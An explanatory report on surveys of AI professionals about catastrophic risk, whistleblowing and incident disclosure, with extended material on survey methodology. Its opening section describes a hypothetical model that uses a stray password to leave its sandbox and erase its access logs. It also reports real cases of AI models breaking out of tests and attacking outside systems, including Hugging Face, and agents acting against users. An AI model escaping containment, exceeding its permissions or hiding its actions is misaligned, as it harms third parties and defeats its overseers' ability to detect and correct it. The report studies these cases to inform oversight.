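# What surveys of AI professionals show about reporting risks and disclosing safety incidents

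## How a safety concern travels from an employee to the outside world

AI professionals are people whose job is to research, build, test or govern AI systems. They work with new systems before anyone else, so they are often the first to see that one is dangerous or that something has gone wrong. Researchers and campaign groups have surveyed and interviewed them about how serious they think the risks are, whether they could report a danger at work without suffering for it, and what AI companies should disclose. These dangers include both ordinary faults and catastrophic risks, which are possible harms on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

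Much of the interest centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), most of what outsiders learn about these companies' practices is information the companies release, either by choice or because a rule requires it. When outsiders learn something the companies have not released, the original source is usually an employee.

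### From an internal test to the public

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer is running an internal test in which a model has to repair software inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should be closed off from all other systems. In the logs, she sees that the model found a password someone had left in a file, used it to enter a company server outside the sandbox, took what it needed, and deleted the record of its access. The repair worked and the server is undamaged. Several steps have to succeed before anyone outside the company hears about this.

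An employee has to notice a problem before she can report it. She may miss it if the model passed its test, because few people read through the logs of a success. Automated monitors catch some of these problems and miss others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those services were already in use and had customers who could complain, whereas an internal test has none.

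The employee then has to judge the problem serious. A colleague might see only a badly built sandbox. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In late May, an internal team had seen the models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the models but decided that the test could go on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main attack began on 8 July, Fortune (2026) reported. With hindsight that the on-call staff did not have in June, OpenAI later wrote that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The type of problem was also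 hard to settle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the event mainly as a security matter and only later as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a task by means their developers did not intend.

If the engineer thinks her finding is serious, she needs to know where to report it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possible recipients: the employer, a government body, and the public, usually through the press. She is raising a concern if she tells her manager, and whistleblowing if she reports a danger or wrongdoing at her own organisation through a formal internal channel, to an authority or to the public. She may not know that such channels exist. One anonymous AI employee quoted in the paper said of government channels,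 "I had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms". This single answer shows that employees can lack this knowledge, but not how often they do.

An employee who knows which channel to use will still think about retaliation before using it. She could be dismissed, lose company shares, or suffer less obvious harm, such as a stalled career. Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason individuals in other safety-critical industries do not report, and that this fear persists even where reports are anonymous.

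After that, the engineer has little control over what happens. The company has to find out which model was involved, what permissions it had and whether the same thing happened in earlier runs, which it can do only if someone kept the logs. Senior people then review the findings. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said that a Safety and Security Committee and a Safety Advisory Group would review its investigation. The engineer may never learn what such a committee concluded about her report.

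Finally, the company either keeps the incident to itself or discloses it to an authority, other developers or the public. OpenAI found the evidence against its own models only on 20 July and disclosed the attack the next day. Hugging Face had already gone public on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had told the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI followed with a long technical account in August, and the newsletter Platformer pointed out that nothing had required the company to publish that much detail. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

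Most concerns could fail to reach the outside world even if each step usually worked. If each of the six steps (noticing, judging, finding a channel, using it, investigating and disclosing) independently succeeded 80% of the time, only about 26% of concerns would get through (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is invented, and many concerns should stop along the way because they turn out to be mistaken. But a survey that measures only one step, such as whether staff know of a channel, doesn't show how often the other five succeed.

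### An employee's report and a company's report

In this section, "reporting" refers to two different acts: an employee reporting on her company, at risk to herself, and a company reporting an incident, at the risk of damage to its reputation, a fine or a lawsuit. Specialists often study the two separately. Wei and Heim, for example, explicitly exclude whistleblowing from their work on incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" even more narrowly, to mean a formal notice to a designated authority, and distinguishes it from the informal exchange of safety knowledge between companies.

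The company's report often depends on the employee's. The people who file notices with a regulator can include only what has reached them, and in the invented case nothing reaches them unless the engineer speaks. An employee can also reveal that a company knew of an incident and failed to file. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues more generally that regulations work better when insiders help to uncover breaches. Breaches are a reasonable worry, since Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of reactions to vaccines.

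It is harder to say how much insiders contribute. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that in other industries whistleblowers bring 40 percent of fraud to light and internal audits 16.5 percent. These figures make it plausible that insiders contribute in AI too, but they don't measure how much, and they concern fraud, which the law already defines and auditors know how to look for. An employee isn't always needed, since monitoring software can raise the alarm, and in the Hugging Face case the victim did. However, an event that stays inside the company has no outside victim to report it.

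### What counts as an incident

In plain usage, a safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim use much the same definition and add two earlier stages. A hazard is a dangerous condition in the system, and a situation arises when the hazard is exposed to an outside environment. This leads to either a near miss or actual harm. In the engineer's case, the hazard is a model that will use a stray password and hide that it did so. The situation is a sandbox with a way out. Entering the server was the near miss, and wiping it would have been the harm. If the sandbox had contained the model, she would have found a hazard but no incident.

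No single definition is agreed. Wei and Heim found no consensus in July 2025, and a year later Sidhu and colleagues still found the definitions inconsistent, above all on whether harm must actually have occurred. The engineer's discovery gets a different answer almost everywhere:

- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so it could take the case.
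- The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "incident" for events that led to harm. It has a separate category, the "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out, and the case would probably belong there.
- The EU's legal term "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has happened, which would leave the case out. The Next Web adds that Europe's reporting rules may not reach a model that its developer uses only internally.
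- California's law covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but only if they materially increase catastrophic risk, and not if the test was designed to elicit the deception. Whether deleting the log counts would therefore depend partly on what the engineer was testing for.

Whether the definition of an incident requires harm matters because near misses are probably far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm, and another estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI follows the same pattern. If it does, a definition that requires harm excludes most of the evidence developers could learn from. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international civil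 aviation rules, by contrast, require no-blame investigations of near misses.

There is still a case for defining reportable incidents narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that voluntary exchange suits near misses better. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have a stake in the matter because they would have to do the reporting. But Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of California's governor, also recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later. Few governments have made much progress with either approach. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30 percent of them.

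### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing through approved routes. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the core case as an employee who sees the employer breaking the law and tells the authorities. The engineer's case is different because quite possibly nobody has broken any law. LawAI gives a starker example, in which a company releases a model even though internal testing shows that, with a little manipulation, it gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower statute would protect a tester who warned the government only if the release violated some law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even a company that ignores its own published safety policy may be acting legally. California has since added protection for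 warnings of catastrophic risk, but the engineer would have to show that her finding concerns such a risk.

Some statutes also protect employees who report harm that hasn't happened yet. They cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) doubts that this helps much, since experts disagree so widely about AI risks that an employee could struggle to prove such a danger. It points to an alternative test of whether the employee reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) are more confident in the existing phrase and reply that courts have never taken it to require a catastrophe. The engineer could probably show that the danger is specific,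 because she can name the model, the server and the date, but she would find it harder to show that it is substantial when the server is unharmed.

The engineer has very likely signed a confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these against whistleblowers, but she cannot know in advance whether a court would do so in her case. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US government report which found that sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of such agreements in an open letter. Trade secret law is a further risk. A US federal statute grants immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. If no law has been broken, the engineer may lack both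 protection against dismissal and immunity for what she reveals.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. LawAI notes that a law protecting every disclosure would let a rival obtain secrets by hiring away the right employee, and might also spread dangerous knowledge. Wilson and colleagues answer that a safety finding doesn't have to contain a trade secret. The engineer can say that the model left its sandbox and erased the evidence, without explaining how the company trained it.

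### Who the "AI professionals" in surveys are

Survey researchers apply the term to at least four groups, and only one of them works where the engineer works.

Published researchers are the easiest to find, since their names are on their papers. They can judge whether a model could plausibly do what the engineer saw, and what it might mean for later systems. But unless they have worked at a frontier developer, they know only from hearsay whether she could safely report it.

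Staff of frontier developers can say first-hand whether they know of a reporting channel, whether they would trust it and what happened when they tried to use it. But they see only part of the process. Someone who has never filed a report can describe the retaliation they expect, which may differ from what people who reported have experienced. The decision to disclose an incident may also rest with a few executives and lawyers. Staff are hard to survey too, because those most afraid of retaliation have the most reason to stay silent. Outside testers may see the same dangerous behaviour as staff, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the company controls their access and can withdraw it.

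Engineers who build products on other companies' models see how those models fail in use, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that signs of an incident are often scattered across such firms. But these engineers do not see the tests that a developer runs before release. When a software engineer at a bank says in a survey that she could report an AI problem at work, her answer describes reporting at the bank, not at the company that developed the model.

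Governance experts, such as lawyers and policy researchers, are a natural group to ask what developers should disclose, because they know what the rules require and how aviation or medicine handles the same problem. They mostly work from public documents, and outsiders who see more usually do so because the companies let them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research group that assesses risks from AI systems, extensive non-public information for a May 2026 report that documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI research group, access to information about the incident over six days. Without such access, governance experts have to ask employees whether they dare to speak.

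## How surveys ask about sensitive subjects, and how their figures can mislead

The public usually sees a survey of employees as a single percentage. To interpret it, readers need to know who the researchers could invite, who answered, what the question was, and which group it is a percentage of.

A survey figure can mislead when a headline applies it to the wrong group. In a hypothetical survey of 200 AI staff, 50 had once had a safety concern, 30 of those 50 kept it to themselves, and 18 of those 30 gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Those 18 people are 60 percent of those who kept quiet, 36 percent of those who had a concern, and 9 percent of all respondents. The headline "60 percent of AI staff fear retaliation" would be wrong, because the 60 percent covers only those who kept quiet.

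### Who could answer, and who did

Some surveys start from a list of people. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that regularly asks AI researchers about the future of the field, contacted every author from six leading publication venues whose contact details it could find, according to its *FAQ*. Of the roughly 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15 percent. The list determines whom the results can describe. An engineer at a frontier developer who had never published at one of the six venues could not have been invited.

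Other surveys circulate an open link. Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, asked people who work in AI about belonging, misconduct and other parts of working life. They shared the link through the mailing lists of groups for under-represented people in AI, and at a large conference with prize games and a draw for gift cards. They report 1,260 participants and 796 complete responses, but the survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link. They expected early-career people and minorities to be over-represented. Of the 796, 442 worked or studied in academia, so the survey's overall figures describe universities more than companies. The paper also gives a completion rate of 73 percent, but 796 is 63 percent of 1,260, so it is worth checking any percentage against the counts behind it.

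A list also lets researchers compare those who answered with those who did not. AI Impacts found that women took part at about 66 percent of the overall rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84 percent. But this comparison works only for characteristics that researchers can look up, and no public record shows which employees have kept quiet about a danger.

### How self-selection changes a result

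People choose whether to answer a survey, and their choice may depend on the very thing the survey is meant to measure. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 400 of them, or 40 percent, have kept quiet about a safety concern. If 15 percent of these 400 answer a survey but only 5 percent of the other 600 do, the researchers receive 60 answers from the silent group and 30 from everyone else. They will report that 67 percent of respondents kept quiet. With the two response rates swapped, they receive 20 answers from the silent group and 90 from the rest, and will report 18 percent. In general:

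observed share = p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0)

Here p is the true share of people who stayed silent, r1 is their response rate, and r0 is the response rate of everyone else.

Either distortion could happen in a survey about speaking up. An employee who regrets having kept quiet may welcome an anonymous chance to say so, while one who kept quiet out of fear may also be afraid to answer the survey. The overall response rate doesn't show which has happened, because it is similar in both cases, at 9 percent in the first and 11 percent in the second.

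A higher response rate does not necessarily help either, because response rates affect the result only through the ratio of r1 to r0. The true odds of silence are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Multiplying them by the response-rate ratio of 3 gives observed odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If reminders tripled both response rates, to 45 and 15 percent, the result would still be 67 percent. Research on real surveys fits this. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and the bias the studies measured.

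Readers can also use the odds to test a published figure. Suppose 80 percent of respondents say they kept quiet, which is odds of 4 to 1. For the true share to be only half, people who kept quiet must have been four times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. A reader who finds that implausible can conclude that a majority probably kept quiet, even without knowing the exact share.

Another check for self-selection is to look at respondents who had little reason to opt in. Critics suspected that people worried about AI had inflated the risk estimates in AI Impacts' surveys. AI Impacts replied that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as the whole sample. This is good evidence against that suspicion. Such a group would be harder to find in a survey about retaliation, because almost any employee might have a personal reason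 to answer or to stay away.

### What the missing answers could be

Survey data set some limits on the true figure even without any assumptions about the people who didn't answer, and Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed how to calculate them. Suppose 10 percent of a workforce answers a survey and 80 percent of those respondents say yes. The people who said yes make up 8 percent of the workforce. The true share is therefore 8 percent if every non-respondent would have said no, 98 percent (8 + 90) if every non-respondent would have said yes, and otherwise somewhere in between.

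The distance between the two bounds equals the share of people who did not answer, here 90 percentage points, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The margin of error usually reported with a poll measures only how much the result would vary by chance if the respondents were a random sample. For 200 respondents and a result of 80 percent, that margin is about 5.5 points either way. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows that the total error is larger than this margin whenever the pollster does not fully know how non-respondents differ from respondents.

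Survey organisations normally avoid such wide bounds by weighting or filling in the data as if nonresponse were random among people with the same recorded characteristics (Manski, 2016, *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*). This assumption is hard to believe when employees fear retaliation, because two engineers of the same age and in the same job may differ in the fear that keeps one of them from answering.

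The worst case is unlikely, since it requires every non-respondent to disagree with the majority of respondents. It is more useful to narrow the bounds with a defensible assumption. If between 20 and 90 percent of the non-respondents in the example would have said yes, the true share lies between 26 and 89 percent. This range is still wide, but readers can see which assumption produced it and debate that assumption.

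AI Impacts made a calculation of this kind for people who started its 2023 survey but dropped out or skipped a question. Even if they had all been the least concerned respondents, the median estimates of extinction risk would have stayed at 5 percent. But 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so very few of their answers were missing. The same calculation for the 85 percent who never started would be consistent with any median. For them, AI Impacts relies on other evidence, such as an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and so gave people with strong views on risk less reason to opt in.

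### Anonymity against proof of employment

Respondents may also hide the truth in their answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only when four conditions hold: the respondent has an audience in mind, believes it could learn the answer, believes it prefers a certain answer, and expects some harm from giving a different one. They name employers among the audiences people fear. An AI company employee asked about suppressed safety concerns could easily meet all four conditions. Researchers can do little about what her employer prefers or how it would punish her, but they can try to convince her that it will never see her answer.

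The most convincing way to assure respondents of anonymity is to collect nothing that identifies them. But then researchers can't easily show that respondents work where they say they do, or that each person answered only once. A company could reliably verify employment by surveying its own staff, but employees fear their employer seeing their answers. Outside researchers could ask respondents to confirm a work email address, but that creates a record linking their names to a survey about whistleblowing.

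The whistleblower non-profit AIWI faced this problem in a survey it developed with Coventry University for staff at six leading AI companies. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI advises people to use a private device and promises "no metadata collection". To keep out impostors, it recruits through channels that give some indication of who is responding, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also says, "We monitor metadata on survey completion". This may be compatible with the earlier promise if that promise covers only data that could identify someone, but a nervous employee can't be sure. The insider questions are a sensible compromise, though a former employee could pass them and a recent recruit might fail.

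Details in the answers can identify people too. A team leader in a small office may be the only person there with her job title and length of service. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore collected no email or IP addresses and published no results for groups of fewer than 30 people, or fewer than 10 within one employer. This protects respondents, but the published results then can't show what a small safety team reported, even though that team may know most about a company's problems. Respondents also protect themselves by withholding details, and 118 of the 796 gave no location for their employer.

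Even a perfectly confidential channel can expose the person who used it, because others may see the actions that follow. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) describes an employee who reports a concern to an independent auditor, which soon investigates her company. The company never sees the report, but it sees the investigation and can guess who spoke if only a few people knew about the problem. A survey carries the same risk if it publishes a comment, or prompts a journalist's question, about something only a few people knew.

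### Faults in the question

A leading question suggests its own answer. "Given the serious dangers of advanced AI, should employees be free to warn the public?" will attract more agreement than the same question without the first clause, and a headline will probably leave that clause out. Survey design can also suggest answers more subtly. Abdulsalam and colleagues phrased all their items positively (for instance, "My perspective is valued, even if it is different from others"), listed the most favourable answer first and offered no neutral option. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, so this design may make workplaces look better than they are.

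A double-barrelled question asks two things at once. Employees who know how to report a concern but do not trust their company to act have no correct answer to "I know how to report a safety concern and trust my company to act on it." If 40 percent disagree, the company cannot tell whether it needs to publicize its reporting channel or improve how it handles reports.

Surveys about barriers to reporting often give respondents a list of reasons and ask them to tick all that apply. A tick is fairly clear, but an empty box could mean that the reason does not apply, or that the respondent was unsure or stopped reading halfway down. The percentages can add up to far more than 100, and a minor worry counts as much as the decisive one. Reasons the researchers did not think of hardly appear in the results. Asking for a yes or no on each reason takes longer but removes most of the doubt about empty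 boxes.

Even when questions are worded carefully, answers can shift with apparently unimportant differences in framing. AI Impacts saw this in its early surveys, so it asks about several topics in more than one way. It also cites an experiment by other researchers in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than otherwise. AI Impacts doubts that an effect this large would replicate, and nobody seems to have observed it again. To catch misunderstandings before a survey starts, the group has test respondents think aloud as they answer.

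Survey design also affects which people a percentage refers to. AI Impacts showed most of its questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a standard question answered it. Some readers wrongly took the smaller numbers of answers as a sign that people had refused to respond. "I don't know" may be the most important answer to a question about how an employer handles misconduct, but Abdulsalam and colleagues include it only in the simple percentages for each item and leave it out of the scores with which they compare groups.

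### Forced randomised response

Statisticians have also developed ways to ask a sensitive question so that no single answer reveals the truth about the respondent. The oldest, randomised response, dates from a 1965 paper by Stanley Warner. In the "forced" version, each respondent rolls a die that the researchers never see before answering a question such as "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself for fear of the consequences?" She says yes if she rolls a one and no if she rolls a six, whatever the truth. On any other roll, which has a probability of 2/3, she answers truthfully.

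They can still work out the overall share, as Zhou (2019), in *Addressing Incentives to Conceal*, explains. If π is the true share, then:

share of yes answers = 1/6 + (2/3)·π

If 45 percent of respondents say yes, π is (0.45 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 42.5 percent. Dividing by 2/3 also multiplies the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, by 1.5. With 400 respondents, the standard error is about 2.5 points for the 45 percent figure and about 3.7 points for the 42.5 percent estimate. Researchers would need 2.25 times as many respondents to get the same precision as they would without the division.

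The protection is only partial. The truthful answer would be yes for 425 of 1,000 respondents, and about 354 of them would say yes. So would about 96 of the other 575. Someone who learned that an employee had said yes could therefore conclude that there was a 79 percent chance that yes was her truthful answer, up from 42.5 percent. She could still deny it, but an employer looking for someone to blame may act without being certain.

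The method also fails if people ignore the die. An employee with nothing to hide may refuse to say yes when she rolls a one, because it feels like a false confession. If only 10 percent of respondents say yes, the formula gives a true share of minus 10 percent. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments in which such worries produced estimates that were sometimes lower than those from direct questions, and sometimes negative.

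Tests against known facts have had mixed results. Zhou cites a study of a 2011 referendum in Mississippi, where a direct question underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points and randomised response came closest to the official result. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, recruited 6,505 people online, gave them a chance to win two dollars by cheating in a dice game, and then asked whether they had cheated. The forced version of randomised response did no better than a direct question. With another variant, more cheaters admitted it, but there were also false confessions. This test is stricter than the Mississippi one because it could separate true confessions from false ones, though its participants had much less to lose than an employee does.

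Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a different solution in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The company cooperated, and the response rate was 63 percent. For some workers, the survey system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints. The researchers argue that methods like the die, which require employees to follow instructions, suit continuous use in organisations poorly because frightened employees can ignore the instructions. Under direct questioning, 1.8 percent of workers reported sexual harassment and 1.5 percent reported physical harassment. With automatic recording, these rates rose by 271 percent and 290 percent respectively. The researchers had no independent record of the harassment, so they could not check individual answers. But the experiment is the closest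 parallel to a survey about retaliation, because the workers were asked about their own supervisors.

Richter and Kusner studied randomness at a later stage, when an auditor decides which company to investigate. If the auditor sometimes follows the reports and sometimes picks at random, a company cannot be sure that an investigation means someone reported it. But strong protection makes this simple scheme nearly useless. Suppose there are ten companies, and the auditor wants to ensure that a company that sees the investigations is at most 5 percentage points more likely to guess correctly whether a given report exists. The auditor could then pick the company with the most reports at most 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Adding random noise to a running count of reports did substantially better in their simulations.

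### List experiments

A list experiment hides each respondent's sensitive answer in a count. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents say how many statements apply to them, but not which ones. Because the groups are alike on average, the difference between their average counts is the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

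Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. The control group heard four statements about the campaign, such as having met a politician personally. A second group also heard "You received money from a party or politician". The counts averaged 1.73 in the control group and 1.93 in the second group, which gives an estimate of about 20 percent for the share who received money. A third group instead heard a statement about having voted for a party or politician because of such money, and the same calculation gives about 23 percent. The true second share cannot be larger than the first, because only people who received money could have voted because of it. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a difference like this.

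This imprecision is the method's main weakness. Only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and the harmless ones add noise to their counts. For 2,000 people, Blair and colleagues calculate a typical standard error of 4.1 points, against 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. Surveys of staff at frontier developers are likely to be far smaller. The following figures apply the same assumptions to 200 respondents and a true share of 40 percent:

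| Method | Standard error | Range covering about 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 3.5 points | 33% to 47% |
| Forced randomised response | 5.3 points | 30% to 50% |
| List experiment | 13 points | 15% to 65% |

The list experiment also assumes that the extra statement does not change how people count the others, and that people count honestly. A respondent to whom every statement applies reveals that the sensitive one does by answering with the full number, so researchers try to include harmless statements that rarely apply together.

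Whether the loss of precision is worthwhile depends on how much people would hide from a direct question. Blair and colleagues compared three decades of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias was usually below 10 percentage points. According to the *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment gives the better estimate only if the bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. By the same calculation, the threshold for 200 respondents is about 12.5 points. Fear can cause a bias that large. The bias averaged 14.2 points in studies where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian government. It may be much smaller for rarer experiences, even if most people who have had them conceal them. In the Bangladeshi factories, the estimated rate of sexual harassment was 7.7 percent, more than four times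 the directly reported rate but only about 6 points higher.

The AI surveys described above do not appear to have used either method. Abdulsalam and colleagues asked about misconduct directly. AI Impacts randomises which version of a question people see, but to test the wording, not to conceal answers. AIWI does not mention dice or lists in its description of its staff survey. This is not unusual. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found "surprisingly few applications" of randomised response in any field.

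The automatic method from Bangladesh may be the most practical choice for surveying a few hundred employees. If software changed a random fifth of all answers to yes, the standard error would grow by only a quarter. But employees would have to trust the software not to keep their original answers, whereas someone who rolls a die at home can see that nobody is watching.

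## What AI researchers say about catastrophic and other risks

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In a larger survey a year later, only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk, roughly the same danger, as their biggest worry about AI. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first survey asked how likely the outcome was and the second asked what worried researchers most.

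Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported the results of the 2023 survey. A team at University College London (UCL) ran the larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), to learn whether the public debate reflects researchers' own opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, presented common arguments about AI risk to a much smaller group.

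| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June to July 2024 | Published 2025 |
| Invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading venues | 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online archive | 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 | 111 |
| Response rate | 15% (14% finished) | 7.6% (5.3% finished) | About 10% |

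### The 5 percent estimate

AI Impacts asked some of its survey respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that, depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

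Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked a narrower question, either about the next 100 years only or about only those catastrophes that result from human inability to control advanced AI. One of these two questions had a median of 10 percent, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader event that includes it. This doesn't mean anyone contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Researchers tend to give round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates.

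The question also covers "severe disempowerment," in which people could survive but lose control of their future. In January 2024 many news outlets ran headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

The median was also 5 percent in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. It did not rise in 2023, although researchers had come to expect very powerful AI much sooner. They gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote its FAQ.

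### The 3 percent who named existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4 percent, or about 126 people. The team presents these results as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive.

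The low figure for existential risk is partly a product of the question. No worry reached 11 percent, and the 7.1 percent for jobs doesn't mean that the other 93 percent of researchers are unconcerned about unemployment. The figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. It listed "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk, though AI Impacts' questions cover much of the same subject matter. The three categories together come to 8.4 percent if no answer was counted in two of them. Adding the vaguer categories "advanced AI" and "safety" brings the total to 12 percent.

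The categories also group harms by cause more than by size, so an answer about terrorists using AI to build a weapon would probably count as malicious use, however many people the weapon might kill. Still, even on the generous count, nearly nine in ten researchers named something else. Most researchers (87 percent) also said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent said that the risks were greater.

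### Why the two figures are compatible

The 5 percent in the surveys is a probability, while the 3 percent is a share of respondents. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction and a 95 percent chance of badly damaging elections through misinformation. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5 percent, but if asked for their greatest worry, all 100 might say misinformation, and the share naming existential risk would then be zero.

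In the AI Impacts survey, 48 percent of respondents who thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. More than half of all respondents also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits.

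The two findings are still in some tension. A 5 percent chance of human extinction would be an enormous danger, so one might expect a person who really believed in it to name it first. Perhaps researchers worry most about harms that are near and likely, even if others would be far worse. Or perhaps many of them give a figure like 5 percent when asked for one but otherwise rarely think about it. The two surveys can't settle the matter because they used different samples, but asking the same people both questions could.

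### Concern and scepticism in the same sample

Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements. 77 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's abstract gives 78), but 43 percent agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". If the same people responded to both statements, at least 20 percent agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). The two views are compatible because a risk can deserve specialists' attention while getting too much attention from everyone else, so the 77 percent figure is weak evidence that respondents were alarmed.

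The groups differed on whether the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These averages appear to come from very few people. All nine of the safety researchers' averages match multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7), as they would if seven people had answered in whole numbers. The other averages fit about 55 academics and 14 people in industry.

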